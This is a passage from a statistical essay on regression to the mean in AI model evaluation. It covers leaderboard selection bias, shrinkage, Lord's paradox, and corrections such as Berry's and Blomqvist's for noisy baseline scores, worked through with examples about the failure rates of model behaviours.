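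The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt and chooses between answers from two unnamed models, and a statistical model turns the wins and losses into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers tested many variants privately and published the score of only one. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

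*The Leaderboard Illusion* measured the effect of luck alone by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from Cohere, where several of the paper's authors work. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, the site's operator, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals, of about 20 points either way, overlap. They do overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise, but a developer who can discard the lower score still benefits from it.

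The two sides also disagree about how much a developer can gain. Singh and colleagues simulated variants with different true scores and reported a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. These figures imply that the variants' scores have standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, so the result depends mainly on the spread that the simulation assumes. LMArena raises this objection in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. It also argues that the simulation mixes two effects, because the winner may be better as well as lucky, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find better variants.

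LMArena's own simulation used identical variants and found that the best of 50 scored about 11 points too high after 3,000 votes. The best of 50 equally good variants should score about 2.25 standard errors too high on average, so the standard error of each score was about 5 points. The intervals for the Aya copies suggest a larger standard error of about 11 points, if they are the usual 95% intervals. At that level, the best of 27 equally good variants would score a little over 20 points too high on average. The bias from luck is probably much smaller than 100 points, but it is large enough to change rankings among close competitors.

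LMArena also argues that the bias fades as new visitors vote. If a developer tests more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena plans to mark the published score as provisional until it has collected 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes are a second measurement and have no selection bias. But if the published score pools all votes, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones leaves about 60% of the original bias. Fresh votes also do not remove the advantage of choosing a truly better variant. In another of Singh and colleagues' simulations, a developer whose variants were weaker on average outranked a stronger competitor that had entered only one variant. LMArena replies that any developer may enter as many variants as the site has capacity for.

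### Charts of record scores

A leaderboard overstates its leader's score even if nobody tests in private, because the leader is the entry with the highest of many noisy scores. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this bias on 14 leaderboards. They drew random samples of the tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full test. They then scaled down the average excess, because a full test is less noisy than a sample. The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. As a check, they chose winners on half of the tasks and scored them again on the other half. The two scores differed by an average of 2.38 points before correcting for the estimated bias and 0.73 points after.

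One of the leaderboards, SWE-bench Verified, had 173 entries by February 2026. The two leaders scored 79.2%, which Xu and colleagues estimated was 0.9 points too high. A single score of 79.2% has a standard error of 1.8 points, but much of that error is shared by all entries and cancels when they are ranked, as in a paired comparison. The 0.9-point correction accounts only for the choice of tasks, not for luck in the models' random choices.

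Charts of progress often plot only the record score to date. That line can never fall, and it will rise even if the models are not improving. Suppose many models all have a true score of 79%, and each attempts its own random set of 500 tasks. The expected record is 1.9 points above the true score after four models, 3.2 after 16 and 4.1 after 50.

The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the rises were smaller than 0.9 points. They could still reflect real improvements, because the 0.9-point figure applies to the leaders of February 2026 and because each earlier record was probably inflated too. But one small rise is weak evidence of progress. If every record is too high by a similar amount, subtracting an early record from a late one largely cancels the errors. A very lucky record can also hide progress for a while, because slightly better models may fail to beat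 it.

### Shrinkage

*Shrinkage* corrects an extreme score by moving it towards the group average before anyone tests again:

shrunken score = μ + λ(x − μ)

This is the formula for the expected second score. The evaluator can estimate μ by averaging the observed scores and σ² by subtracting δ² from their variance.

Suppose behaviour A fails on 32% of 100 prompts, and behaviour B fails on 29% of 400 prompts. Behaviour A has a reliability of 0.61, so its shrunken score is 20 + 0.61 × 12 = 27.3%. Behaviour B's score has an error of 2 points and a reliability of 25/(25 + 4) = 0.86, so its shrunken score is 20 + 0.86 × 9 = 27.8%. Behaviour B now ranks as worse because the evaluator has better evidence that its failure rate is high.

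For behaviours tested on 100 prompts, shrinkage reduces the typical error from 4 points to 3.1. Hu and Tang applied shrinkage to one series of rewritten instructions, using only data from the 16 questions on which the system chose the winners. The winners' average advantage on those questions was 5.0 points too high before shrinkage and within 0.6 points of the correct value afterwards. Estimates of λ from a single series were imprecise, so another series could easily have given a worse result.

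Shrinkage is most accurate on average, but it makes truly extreme behaviours look too ordinary. For example, a behaviour with a true failure rate of 35% will have a shrunken score of 29% on average. An evaluator looking for dangerous behaviours may prefer to retest the worst ones instead of relying on shrunken scores.

Shrinkage can also pull a score towards the wrong average. Suppose 10 of the 40 behaviours appear in long conversations and have a mean failure rate of 26%, while the other 30 appear in single answers and have a mean of 18%. The overall mean is still 20%, and if the true rates within each group have a variance of 13, σ² is still 25 for the whole set. A long-conversation behaviour with an observed rate of 20% stays at 20% when shrunk towards the overall mean. Within its own group, however, the reliability is 13/(13 + 16) = 0.45, and the best estimate is 26 − 0.45 × 6 = 23.3%,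 so its score will probably move away from the overall mean on a second test. An evaluator who knows of such groups before looking at the scores should shrink each score towards its own group's mean, although small groups give imprecise means.

### What a third round adds

A group chosen for its extreme scores in the first round should move towards the mean in the second round, but no further in the third. If the correlation between any two rounds is a, which equals λ when true scores stay the same, a group that starts at a distance d from the mean has expected distances of d, ad, ad and ad over four rounds. The evaluator selected the group for its errors in the first round, but its errors in the second and third rounds both average zero. *Regression Toward the Mean and the Study of Change* (Nesselroade, Stigler and Baltes, 1980) uses the term "expectation fallacy" for the belief that scores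 will keep moving towards the mean. Multiplying the distance by a in every round would wrongly give d, ad, a²d and a³d.

In the example, the worst quarter goes from 28.1% in the first round to 25.0% in the second, and stays at 25.0% in the third. The mistaken argument gives 23.0% for the third round. Nesselroade and colleagues therefore advise using the first round only to choose the group and measuring change from the second round onwards.

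When an evaluator selects again based on a later round, the selected scores are expected to regress again, though not necessarily towards the overall mean. Suppose a behaviour has a failure rate of 30% in the first round, and the evaluator selects it in the second because the rate has fallen to 20%. Its expected failure rate in the third round is 23.8%, because the best prediction uses both earlier scores.

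True scores may also change from round to round. Nesselroade and colleagues show that scores in later rounds then follow different paths. In one of their models, each unit's true score keeps only part of its distance from the mean, while new influences push it up or down. In another, initial advantages and disadvantages grow. The table applies these models to the worst-scoring quarter of units.

| True scores | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
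|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay the same | 28.1% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Keep 80% of their distance from the mean each round, plus new influences | 28.1% | 24.0% | 23.2% | 22.5% |
| Move away from the mean each round by a fifth of their original distance | 28.1% | 26.0% | 26.9% | 27.9% |

Scores fall from the first round to the second in every row, so two rounds cannot show which model is right. A third round can help if it has enough data. The average of ten behaviours on 100 prompts each has a standard error of 1.3 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 1.8 points. A change from the second round to the third would have to exceed about 3.5 points to be statistically significant, and none of the changes in the table is that large.

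### Regression and real convergence

In *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business* (1933), the statistician Horace Secrist observed that firms with very high profits tended to earn less the next year, while firms with very low profits tended to earn more. He concluded that all firms were converging towards mediocrity. However, profits can show this pattern every year while the gap between good and bad firms stays just as wide. Harold Hotelling pointed out the error in 1933, but Kelly and Price (2005) note that prominent economists later repeated it.

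The same mistake is possible with AI models. Cacioli found that between model versions, low scores on exam questions mostly rose and high scores mostly fell. Either noise alone or real convergence can produce this pattern.

To distinguish regression to the mean from real convergence, an evaluator can compare the spread of all the scores in the two rounds. Regression to the mean leaves the spread unchanged because new extreme scores replace the old ones, whereas real convergence shrinks the spread of the true scores. Suppose a new version halves every behaviour's distance from the mean, so that the standard deviation of the true scores, σ, falls from 5 points to 2.5. The standard deviation of the observed rates then falls from 6.4 points to 4.7. The evaluator should subtract the sampling variance, δ², from the observed variance in each round before comparing them, because using more prompts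 in the second round would also narrow the observed spread. With 40 behaviours and 100 prompts each, even this halving would be borderline statistically significant.

True scores can change even when their spread stays constant, so an evaluator who looks only at the spread would miss these changes. In the second row of the table above, some true scores drift towards the mean while new influences push others away from it, so the scores as a group do not converge.

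## Should change be compared directly or adjusted for the first score?

Evaluators often want to know which of two groups improved more, for example whether one developer made more progress than another. They can compare the groups' average changes directly, or compare only units that started with the same score, since units with high first scores tend to change differently from units with low ones. The two methods can disagree even when the scores contain no noise. Noise in the first score causes further problems, but the examples below treat every first score as a true score.

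### The conditional change model

In the *conditional change model*, an evaluator regresses the change score on the baseline score and other explanatory variables:

x₂ − x₁ = a + b·x₁ + c·G + e

Here x₁ and x₂ are a unit's scores in the two rounds, G is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, and e is the part of the change that the regression doesn't explain. The coefficient c is the expected difference in change between units from different groups with the same baseline score. The coefficient b is usually negative, because high scores tend to fall and low scores tend to rise.

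*Analysis of covariance*, or ANCOVA, is a regression of the second score on the same variables. Adding x₁ to both sides of the equation above gives

x₂ = a + (1 + b)·x₁ + c·G + e

Clifton and Clifton (2019) point out in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* that the two regressions differ only in the coefficient of the baseline, by exactly 1. The estimate of c and its confidence interval are the same in both, so an evaluator who adjusts for the baseline can analyse either the change or the second score. Whether the evaluator adjusts at all does matter, because leaving x₁ out of the first equation sets b to 0 and makes c the plain difference between the groups' average changes.

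If D₁ and D₂ are the gaps between the groups' average scores in the two rounds, and s = 1 + b is the slope of the second score on the first within each group, then

difference in average change = D₂ − D₁

adjusted difference = D₂ − s·D₁

The two results differ by (1 − s)·D₁, so they agree if the groups start level or if s is 1.

### Lord's paradox

Suppose an evaluator tests one model from each of two developers for 40 undesirable behaviours, before and after an update. The average failure rate is 10% for developer A and 20% for developer B in both rounds. Each behaviour's failure rate keeps, on average, 60% of its distance from its developer's mean, but new influences raise some rates and lower others, so the spread stays the same.

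Neither average has moved, so the difference in average change is 0. The adjusted difference is 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4 points. The regression lines show where the 4 points come from:

| Failure rate in the first round | Expected second rate, developer A | Expected second rate, developer B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| 15% | 13% | 17% | 4 points |
| 20% | 16% | 20% | 4 points |

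The psychometrician Frederic Lord described this conflict, now known as *Lord's paradox*, in 1967. In his example, a university weighs its students in September and again in June to study the effects of its dining hall food. The boys' average weight stays the same, and so does the girls'. One statistician compares the average changes and sees no sign that the diet affected either sex. Another adjusts for September weight and concludes that boys gained more than girls.

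The difference in average change shows whether the gap between the developers is growing or shrinking, and here it is staying the same. The adjusted difference is more useful for predicting how a particular behaviour's failure rate will change. If a behaviour fails 15% of the time in both models, the evaluator should expect that rate to drop to 13% at developer A and rise to 17% at developer B. Both results describe the data correctly without assuming anything about causes.

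Developer B can do worse at every starting rate without doing worse on average because the groups contain different mixes of starting scores, as Pearl (2016) explains in *Lord's Paradox Revisited*. Most of developer B's behaviours start at high rates, and each extra point in the first round lowers the expected change by 0.4 points. Its average starting rate is 10 points higher, which lowers its average change by 4 points and cancels the 4-point disadvantage it has at each starting rate.

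The single figure of 4 points also depends on the two lines being parallel. If developer B's slope were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the difference would be 1 point for behaviours that start at 10% and 4 points for those that start at 20%. An evaluator can check for unequal slopes by adding the product of x₁ and G to the regression.

### Does either answer describe a cause?

Lord concluded that no statistical procedure could reliably allow for differences between groups that existed before a study began. He leaned towards change scores in later writing, according to *Lord's 'paradox' explained* (Tennant, Tomova and colleagues, 2023).

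Holland and Rubin, in *On Lord's Paradox*, accept both statisticians' descriptions of the weights but say that the causal conclusions are neither correct nor incorrect, because each depends on different assumptions. All of Lord's students ate the university's food, so nobody knows what they would have weighed in June on another diet. The same problem would arise if both developers had added new safety training between the rounds. The scores from the two rounds can't show whether the training had an effect, because nobody knows what the failure rates would have been without it. If they would have stayed at 10% and 20%, the training had no effect on either average. If they would have risen to 15% and 25%, it lowered each developer's rate by 5 percentage points.

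Pearl asks about the effect of sex instead of the effect of diet. Sex influences September weight, which in turn influences June weight, so September weight is a *mediator*, a step on the way from cause to outcome. In the example with two developers, belonging to developer B adds 10 points to both the first and the second score. Of the 10 points added to the second score, 0.6 × 10 = 6 come through the first score and 4 come by other routes. The total effect of developer on change is therefore 10 − 10 = 0, and the direct effect, with the first score held fixed, is 4. On this reading, each statistician was right about a different effect. The reading assumes that nothing else influences both scores.

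Tennant and colleagues reject this compromise. They argue that a causal question about change concerns only the part of the change that the baseline has not already determined, and that both methods are meant to estimate that part. They simulated Lord's example with a direct effect of 6 kg. With perfectly measured weights, the adjusted model gave 6.0 kg and comparing change scores gave 0.0 kg.

This result shows, as Pearl's analysis also implies, that change scores can miss a direct effect entirely. It does not show that everyone who asks about change wants the direct effect. A regulator who asks whether developer B is catching up with developer A needs the answer 0. "Developer" is also a vague cause, much as Tennant and colleagues say of sex, because it covers a company's data, staff and training methods. A question about one of those is easier to answer and more useful.

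Adjustment can also go wrong when the baseline is measured without error. In a second simulation, Tennant and colleagues added physical activity, which depended on sex and affected both weights. The adjusted estimate was then 2.4 kg instead of the correct 6.0 kg. They recovered the correct figure with *g-computation*, which models the activity explicitly but requires knowing about it and measuring it. A developer's choice of training data could have the same effect in a comparison of two versions of a model.

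The two groups' starting failure rates also need to overlap. If the rates at each developer have a standard deviation of 5 points, both developers have behaviours near 15% that the evaluator can compare. If the standard deviation is 2 points, hardly any behaviours start at the same rate, and the 4-point difference depends on extending both lines into a range with almost no data.

In some cases Pearl considers only the adjusted answer correct. He discusses a version of the story, by Howard Wainer and Lisa Brown, in which heavier students tend to choose one dining hall and lighter students the other. In this version, September weight influences the choice of hall, so it is a *confounder*, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. A fair comparison of the diets must therefore compare students of equal September weight. The same reasoning applies when a developer chooses to repair certain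 behaviours because they scored badly.

### Random assignment

If treatment is assigned to units at random, both methods give the right effect on average. Suppose a developer randomly picks 20 of its 40 behaviours for extra training, and the training affects only those 20. High and low baseline scores are equally likely to fall in either group, so the expected baseline gap D₁ is 0 and the two formulas have the same expected result.

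In a single experiment, the groups may still differ by chance. Suppose the trained behaviours average 22% in the first round and the others 20%, the slope is 0.6, and the training does nothing. In the second round, the trained behaviours are expected to score 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points higher, so comparing only the second scores makes the training look harmful. Their average change is expected to be 0.8 points lower than the others', so comparing changes makes it look helpful. The adjusted difference is 1.2 − 0.6 × 2 = 0. For this reason, Clifton and Clifton recommend adjusting for the baseline even in randomised trials.

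Adjustment also gives a more precise answer. If the scores have the same variance V in both rounds and a correlation r between rounds, the variance within each group that obscures the treatment effect is

| What the evaluator compares | Variance | With r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Second scores only | V | 1.00 V |
| Change scores | 2V(1 − r) | 0.80 V |
| Scores adjusted for the baseline | V(1 − r²) | 0.64 V |

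At a correlation of 0.6, comparing change scores requires 25% more behaviours to match the precision of adjusting for the first score. Below a correlation of 0.5, change scores are noisier than second scores alone. *Analyses of 'change scores' do not estimate causal effects in observational data*, by Tennant and other colleagues, also describes change scores as unbiased but less efficient when the treatment is unrelated to the baseline.

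### Stable differences between existing groups

Evaluators can rarely assign training methods to developers at random. Suppose developer B adopts a new method between the rounds and its average failure rate falls from 20% to 15%, while developer A changes nothing and stays at 10%. The difference in average change is −5 points. The adjusted difference is the second-round gap of 5 points minus 0.6 times the first-round gap of 10 points, which is −1 point.

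The two estimates rest on different guesses about what developer B would have scored without the new method. Comparing change scores assumes that the 10-point gap would have lasted, which puts developer B at 20%. Economists call this assumption *parallel trends* and the comparison *difference-in-differences*. The adjusted model assumes that developer B's behaviours would have followed the same line as developer A's, so the gap would have shrunk to 6 points and developer B would have scored 16%.

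Wheeler, in *A Festschrift (blog post) for Lord, his paradox and Novick's prediction*, gives a short derivation in favour of change scores. If an unobserved characteristic u affects both rounds equally, and T is 1 for treated units and 0 for others, then

x₁ = u and x₂ = u + effect × T, so x₂ − x₁ = effect × T

Subtracting the first score from the second removes the hidden difference u, even if u is strongly related to who gets the treatment. Critics of change scores object that this assumes a slope of 1 between the two scores. Wheeler agrees that this slope is unrealistic in most situations, but he still prefers change scores when u is large and closely tied to the treatment.

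He may concede too much. In his equations, u belongs to each unit, so an untreated unit's score never changes and the slope has to be 1. If u belongs to the developer instead, the scores of its behaviours can vary around a stable developer mean, as they do in the first example. The slope within each developer is then 0.6, but the gap between the developers doesn't shrink. An evaluator therefore can't predict the gap between groups from the slope within them, but can check how the gap changed over several earlier rounds if those scores are available. If it stayed near 10 points before developer B adopted the new method, parallel trends is the more plausible assumption. If it was already closing, the 5-point improvement probably includes some progress that would have happened anyway.

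Saito (2020), in *When is it most appropriate to control for initial scores?*, found Lord's pattern in the scores of 735 Americans who took the same ten-word vocabulary test in 2010 and 2012 as part of the General Social Survey. White respondents averaged 6.56 and then 6.58, while Black respondents averaged 5.19 and then 5.24. The difference in average change (White minus Black) was −0.03 words, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to 0.27. After adjustment for the first score, the difference was 0.41 words, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.69. Men and women had nearly equal first scores on average, and both methods gave a difference of 0.13 words between them.

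Saito also tried the *residual change score*, a shortcut in which the analyst fits one line to everybody and compares the groups' average distances from it. It gave 0.37 for the racial groups. Because the line is fitted without accounting for group membership, the lasting gap between the groups makes it too steep. In the example with two developers at steady rates of 10% and 20%, and a standard deviation of 5 points within each, the shared slope would be 0.8 and the shortcut would give a difference of 2 points instead of 4.

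Saito recommends change scores for stable, existing groups that start at different levels, because each group moves towards its own mean. His data cannot confirm this, since no treatment took place between the rounds and neither method had a known effect to recover. He also suggests running several methods and interpreting the results more cautiously if they disagree.

For comparisons with a treatment, Ding and Li (2019), in *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment*, show that when the true effect is positive, wrongly assuming parallel trends overestimates it and wrongly relying on adjustment underestimates it. If developer B's reduction in failures counts as the positive effect, change scores give an estimate of 5 points and the adjusted model gives 1. Each estimate is right if its assumption holds. The effect lies between them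 in many intermediate cases, such as when the gap would have shrunk to 8 points without the method. If the gap would have widened or closed completely, the effect lies outside the range. Which estimate is larger also depends on which developer starts with the worse score. If developer A had adopted the method and gone from 10% to 5% while developer B stayed at 20%, change scores would show a reduction of 5 points and the adjusted model a reduction of 9.

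Ding and Li also warn that whether trends are parallel depends on the scale of measurement. If developer B's failure rate falls from 20% to 15% and the other developer's falls from 10% to 7.5%, both fall by a quarter, so the trends are parallel in proportional terms. In percentage points, however, developer B improves twice as much. Failure rates cannot fall below zero, so a developer that starts near zero has little room to improve in points. An evaluator should therefore choose the appropriate scale before looking at the changes.

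## What goes wrong when the first score is noisy, and can it be corrected?

When an evaluator regresses change on the baseline score, measurement error in the baseline affects both variables. Error that raises a behaviour's first score lowers its measured change by the same amount, so the regression links high first scores to improvement even if no behaviour changed.

### The crude slope

Ecologists have the same problem when they ask, for example, whether lizards that already tolerate heat well gain less from further exposure. Fontanari and Santos (2025), in *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction*, start from a simple model of a unit's true change:

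true change = α + β × true first score + ζ

The coefficient β is the true slope of change on baseline. A negative β means that high scores really do fall more than low ones. The last term, ζ, is change that has nothing to do with the first score, and its variance is ν². If e₁ and e₂ are the measurement errors in the two rounds, then

observed first score = true first score + e₁

observed change = true change + e₂ − e₁

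The true first score contributes βσ² to the covariance of these two quantities. The error e₁ appears in both with opposite signs, so it contributes −δ². No other terms are correlated. Dividing the covariance by the variance of the observed first score gives the *crude slope*:

crude slope = (βσ² − δ²)/(σ² + δ²)

In the example of 40 behaviours tested on 100 prompts each, σ² is 25 and δ² is 16. If change does not depend on the baseline, β is 0 and the expected crude slope is −16/41, or about −0.39. If β is −0.5, the expected crude slope is −28.5/41, or about −0.70. ν² and the error in the second score make the slope less precise but do not bias it, since neither appears in the formula.

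With 40 behaviours, the crude slope has a standard error of about 0.13 when nothing has changed. An evaluator who compared an unchanged model with itself on fresh prompts and tested whether the slope differed from zero would get a significant result more than 80% of the time. Adding behaviours would make this false result more likely, because the estimate would vary less around −0.39.

Regressing the second score on the first, instead of the change, does not avoid the problem. Rearranging the formula gives

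1 + crude slope = λ(1 + β)

The left side is the slope of the second observed score on the first, which equals the noise-free slope multiplied by the reliability. Epidemiologists call this effect of noise *regression dilution*. *The Same Problem by Different Names* (Fontanari and Santos, 2026) shows that it has the same mathematical form as regression to the mean caused by a noisy baseline.

### False differences between groups

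An error in the slope also distorts comparisons between groups, so it matters even to an evaluator who only wants to compare two groups. Suppose the models of developers A and B have average failure rates of 10% and 20% in both rounds, and no behaviour's true rate changes. Within each group, σ is 5 points and δ is 4. The slope of the second score on the first should be 1, but noise lowers it to 0.61. The adjusted difference is then 10 − 0.61 × 10 = 3.9 points instead of 0, so developer B's behaviours seem to have got worse relative to developer A's.

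The cause is regression to the mean within each group. If two behaviours both score 15% in the first round, the expected second score is 13.0% for the one from developer A and 17.0% for the one from developer B.

In general, noise adds (1 − λ)(1 + β) times the baseline gap to the adjusted difference. In the previous section's example of Lord's paradox, where the true scores kept 60% of their distance from each developer's mean, this much noise in the first score would raise the adjusted difference from 4 points to 6.3. Testing more behaviours does not reduce the error, but using 400 prompts per behaviour cuts it from 3.9 points to 1.4 in the example where nothing changes. If the groups have the same expected baseline, as they do under random assignment, the expected error is zero. The plain difference in average change also avoids this bias because it does not use the slope.

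### Berry's correction

Berry and colleagues proposed a correction for drug trials in 1984, and Kelly and Price later popularised it among ecologists. The analyst doesn't need to estimate the noise, only to calculate the correlation ρ between the observed scores in the two rounds and add 1 − ρ to the crude slope. If nothing has changed between rounds, ρ equals λ and the expected crude slope is λ − 1, so the corrected slope is 0.

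The correction works less well when something has changed. A regression slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the standard deviations, so

Berry slope = ρ × (SD of second scores / SD of first scores − 1)

The Berry slope is therefore zero if the spread of observed scores is the same in both rounds, whatever happened to the individual units. The table gives the expected results for the running example with a very large number of behaviours. The last column shows Blomqvist's correction, which uses the reliability.

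| What happens to the true failure rates | True slope | Crude | Berry | Blomqvist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Each shifts at random, with a standard deviation of 3 points | 0 | −0.39 | +0.06 | 0 |
| Each moves halfway to the mean | −0.5 | −0.70 | −0.11 | −0.5 |
| Each moves halfway to the mean on average, but new influences keep the spread constant | −0.5 | −0.70 | 0 | −0.5 |

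In the last row, Berry's correction would give zero even if the scores contained no noise and the crude slope were exactly right. (For cases like the second row, Fontanari and Santos also print a formula that makes the Berry slope negative. It contradicts their general formula, which gives the positive value shown here.)

Fontanari and Santos describe Berry's correction as shrinkage towards "no change" that is stronger when the two scores are less correlated. This helps when there is no dependence on the baseline. In their earlier simulations, based on figures from a blood pressure study, the correction had the smallest typical error of the practical methods when β was 0 and the sample was below 200. But an evaluator who knew that β was 0 would not need to estimate it, and an estimate near 0 is weak evidence that β is 0 because the method often gives such estimates when β is large.

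### Blomqvist's correction

Blomqvist's correction, from 1977, solves the crude slope formula for β:

corrected slope = (1 + crude slope)/λ − 1

With a crude slope of −0.70 and a reliability λ of 0.61, the corrected slope is about −0.5. The correction is right on average in large samples, but it needs an estimate of the noise variance δ² from outside the two scores, and dividing by λ magnifies the random error in the crude slope.

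In Fontanari and Santos's simulations with 100 units and a reliability of 0.69, the corrected slope had about twice the variance of the crude one. The running example has 40 behaviours and lower reliability. If the model hasn't changed, the corrected slope in that example has a standard error of about 0.25, so it could easily come out at −0.4 or +0.4.

The correction can also fail in small samples, because it estimates σ² by subtracting δ² from the observed variance of the first scores, and the result can be close to zero or negative. With 10 behaviours, the observed variance would fall below 16 about 6% of the time. Fontanari and Santos found that the corrected slope became unstable below about 50 units, and that the crude slope had a smaller typical error below that size when β was −0.5. That is a poor reason to report the crude slope as an estimate of β, because its bias always has the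 same sign in such cases and does not shrink with more data.

The correction also fixes group comparisons. Dividing the slope of 0.61 by the reliability of 0.61 gives a corrected slope of 1, which removes the false difference of 3.9 points. The correction requires the reliability within each group. If the two developers have equally many behaviours, pooling them adds the gap between the groups to the true variance and raises the reliability λ to 0.76. Using this value would leave a false difference of about 2 points.

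Some methods make an assumption about the two scores instead of estimating δ². One of them, *major axis regression*, fits the line with the smallest perpendicular distances to the data points, and gives the right slope if both scores scatter equally around the true line. Two evaluation rounds with the same number of prompts have roughly equal measurement errors, but the second score also contains ζ, so it scatters more around the line. In the second row of the table, major axis regression would give a slope of change of +0.20 instead of 0. Fontanari and Santos conclude that measuring the reliability of the first score, which they call repeatability, is the most effective way to deal with the problem.

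### Testing the crude slope

Fontanari and Santos advise against correcting the data. They recommend using a *bootstrap* to compare the crude slope with λ − 1, the slope that noise alone would produce. The analyst draws units at random from the sample, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, then calculates its crude slope. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the slopes form a confidence interval. If λ − 1 lies inside the interval, the data are compatible with a true slope of zero.

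They demonstrate this on a simulated sample of 100 patients whose blood pressure changed independently of its starting level. The crude slope was −0.42, with an interval from −0.57 to −0.29, so a test against zero would have shown a significant effect. But the reliability was 0.69, so the slope should instead be tested against −0.31, which lies inside the interval.

Their analysis of 111 blue tits shows how much the choice of method can matter. They tested whether birds with long telomeres, the protective caps on chromosomes, lose more telomere length with age. The crude slope of change on initial length was −0.77, while Berry's correction gave about 0.01 and Blomqvist's gave −0.52. The bootstrap interval for the crude slope ran from −1.04 to −0.517. With a published repeatability (λ) of 0.479, noise alone would produce a slope of −0.521, just inside the interval. The same source also gave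 a repeatability of 0.398, which would put the expected slope at −0.60, well inside the interval. Because the test treats λ as known exactly, an evaluator should repeat it with every plausible value.

When nobody knows the repeatability, the analyst can still report which values would change the conclusion. For 30 lizards, the interval ran from −1.26 to −0.415, so the data contradict a true slope of zero only if repeatability is above 0.585.

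Repeatability still has to be measured, however many units there are. If the two rounds of the running example gave a variance of 41 each and a covariance of 25, the scores would fit a true slope of 0 with a reliability of 0.61 just as well as a true slope of −0.39 with a reliability of 1. Fontanari and Santos calculated the range of slopes that fit their data equally well. The range was −0.88 to 0.28 for the 30 lizards and nearly as wide for the 111 blue tits, from −0.77 to 0.24.

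With 40 behaviours and a known reliability, the test will detect a change about 80% of the time if every true failure rate moves halfway to the mean, but only about half the time if new influences keep the spread constant. The test also does not estimate the size of the true slope, so an evaluator still needs Blomqvist's correction or an equivalent for that.

### Latent change score models

Psychologists often study change with *latent change score models*. These define the second score as the first score plus an unobserved change, with both weights fixed at 1, and estimate what predicts that change. Many researchers include the first score among the predictors. When each round provides a single score, the latent change is the observed difference, so the model has not removed the noise, even though the word "latent" suggests it has.

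Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues (2023), in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate*, tested these models on simulated people whose true scores never changed. Each group had 10,000 people and a predictor correlated to some degree with the true score. Adjusting for the first score usually produced an apparent effect of the predictor on change. Measuring the outcome with four indicators per occasion gave the same results. Combining indicators removes errors specific to each one, but not errors that affect all four on the same day, such as those caused by an illness, which the simulation also included. A server fault could similarly affect scores on all the prompts in an evaluation round.

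More reliable measurement did not consistently reduce the false effects either, partly because Sorjonen and colleagues divided each effect by the standard deviation of change, which also shrinks when the scores are less noisy. In percentage points, the false difference does shrink with better measurement, as in the comparison of the two developers.

Sorjonen and colleagues propose a check that requires no estimate of noise. The analyst swaps the two rounds, adjusts for the second score and predicts the change from the second round to the first. If a predictor really makes scores rise, its effect on this backward change should be negative. For the two unchanged developers, the forward analysis shows developer B getting worse by 3.9 points relative to developer A, while the backward analysis implies that B improved by 3.9 points relative to A. These conclusions contradict each other, so the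 evaluator should trust neither.

They applied the check to a study of 563 adolescents and young adults, which had concluded that vocabulary and reasoning help each other develop. Adjusted for initial reasoning, the standardised effect of vocabulary on later gains in reasoning was 0.20. In reversed time it should have been negative, but it was 0.09 and not statistically significant. Without adjustment for initial reasoning, the effect was −0.02.

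Failing the check doesn't show that noise is the cause. In the Lord's paradox example, the adjusted difference is 4 points in both directions even though the scores contain no measurement error, because the behaviours really drift towards their developer's mean. Failing the check also doesn't rule out a real change. If all of developer B's failure rates really fell by 3 points, from an average of 20% to 17%, noise would still produce an adjusted difference of +0.9 points forwards and +5.7 backwards. Sorjonen and colleagues simulated only cases without a true effect and warn against generalising beyond those cases.

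Their remedy is to compare change scores directly, which lets the first score and the change correlate without using the first score as a predictor. This removes the bias from noise, but it estimates average change rather than change among units with the same starting score. An evaluator who needs the second estimate has to measure the noise.

### Rerunning the old version

Medical researchers often cannot measure a patient's baseline again once treatment has begun. Wang notes that people cannot completely forget their previous thoughts and that doctors cannot undo a treatment to get another independent result. A language model does not retain a test unless someone stores it, so an evaluator can rerun the old version months after its successor appeared and estimate δ² from the repeated runs. The evaluator needs a copy of the old version or a provider that still offers it unchanged.

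The evaluator can also reduce the noise directly by rerunning the old version. If the evaluator averages four runs of the old version on one set of prompts and tests the new version on the same set, the expected crude slope for an unchanged model is only −0.05. In the comparison of two developers, the false difference would be about 0.5 points, which may be too small to need correcting.

### Which noise belongs in δ²?

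The correction should count only errors in the first score that the second round does not repeat, so δ² depends on whether both rounds use the same prompts. The figures below assume the earlier split of the 16 squared points of error into 6.7 from random variation in the answers and 9.3 from the choice of prompts.

When the repeat evaluation uses fresh prompts, δ² includes the variance from both the choice of prompts and the random answers. Reusing the same prompts makes the effect of prompt choice part of the true score, so δ² includes only the variance from the random answers. The true score's variance between behaviours then rises to 25 + 9.3 = 34.3, and the reliability is 34.3/41 = 0.84.

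| Prompts in the second round | Errors that count | δ² | Reliability | Expected crude slope if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Random answers and choice of prompts | 16 | 0.61 | −0.39 |
| The same | Random answers only | 6.7 | 0.84 | −0.16 |

Setting δ² to the wrong value in Blomqvist's correction makes an unchanged model appear to change. If the evaluator reused the prompts but set δ² to 16, the corrected slope would be +0.37, as if the worst behaviours were getting worse. If the evaluator used fresh prompts but set δ² to 6.7, the slope would be −0.27, as if the behaviours were converging.

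If the old version is no longer available and both rounds used the same prompts, with one run each, the evaluator knows only that δ² is between 0 and 16. The expected crude slope for an unchanged model is therefore between 0 and −0.39, and a crude slope clearly below −0.39 would be evidence of a real dependence on the baseline.

### The split-sample method

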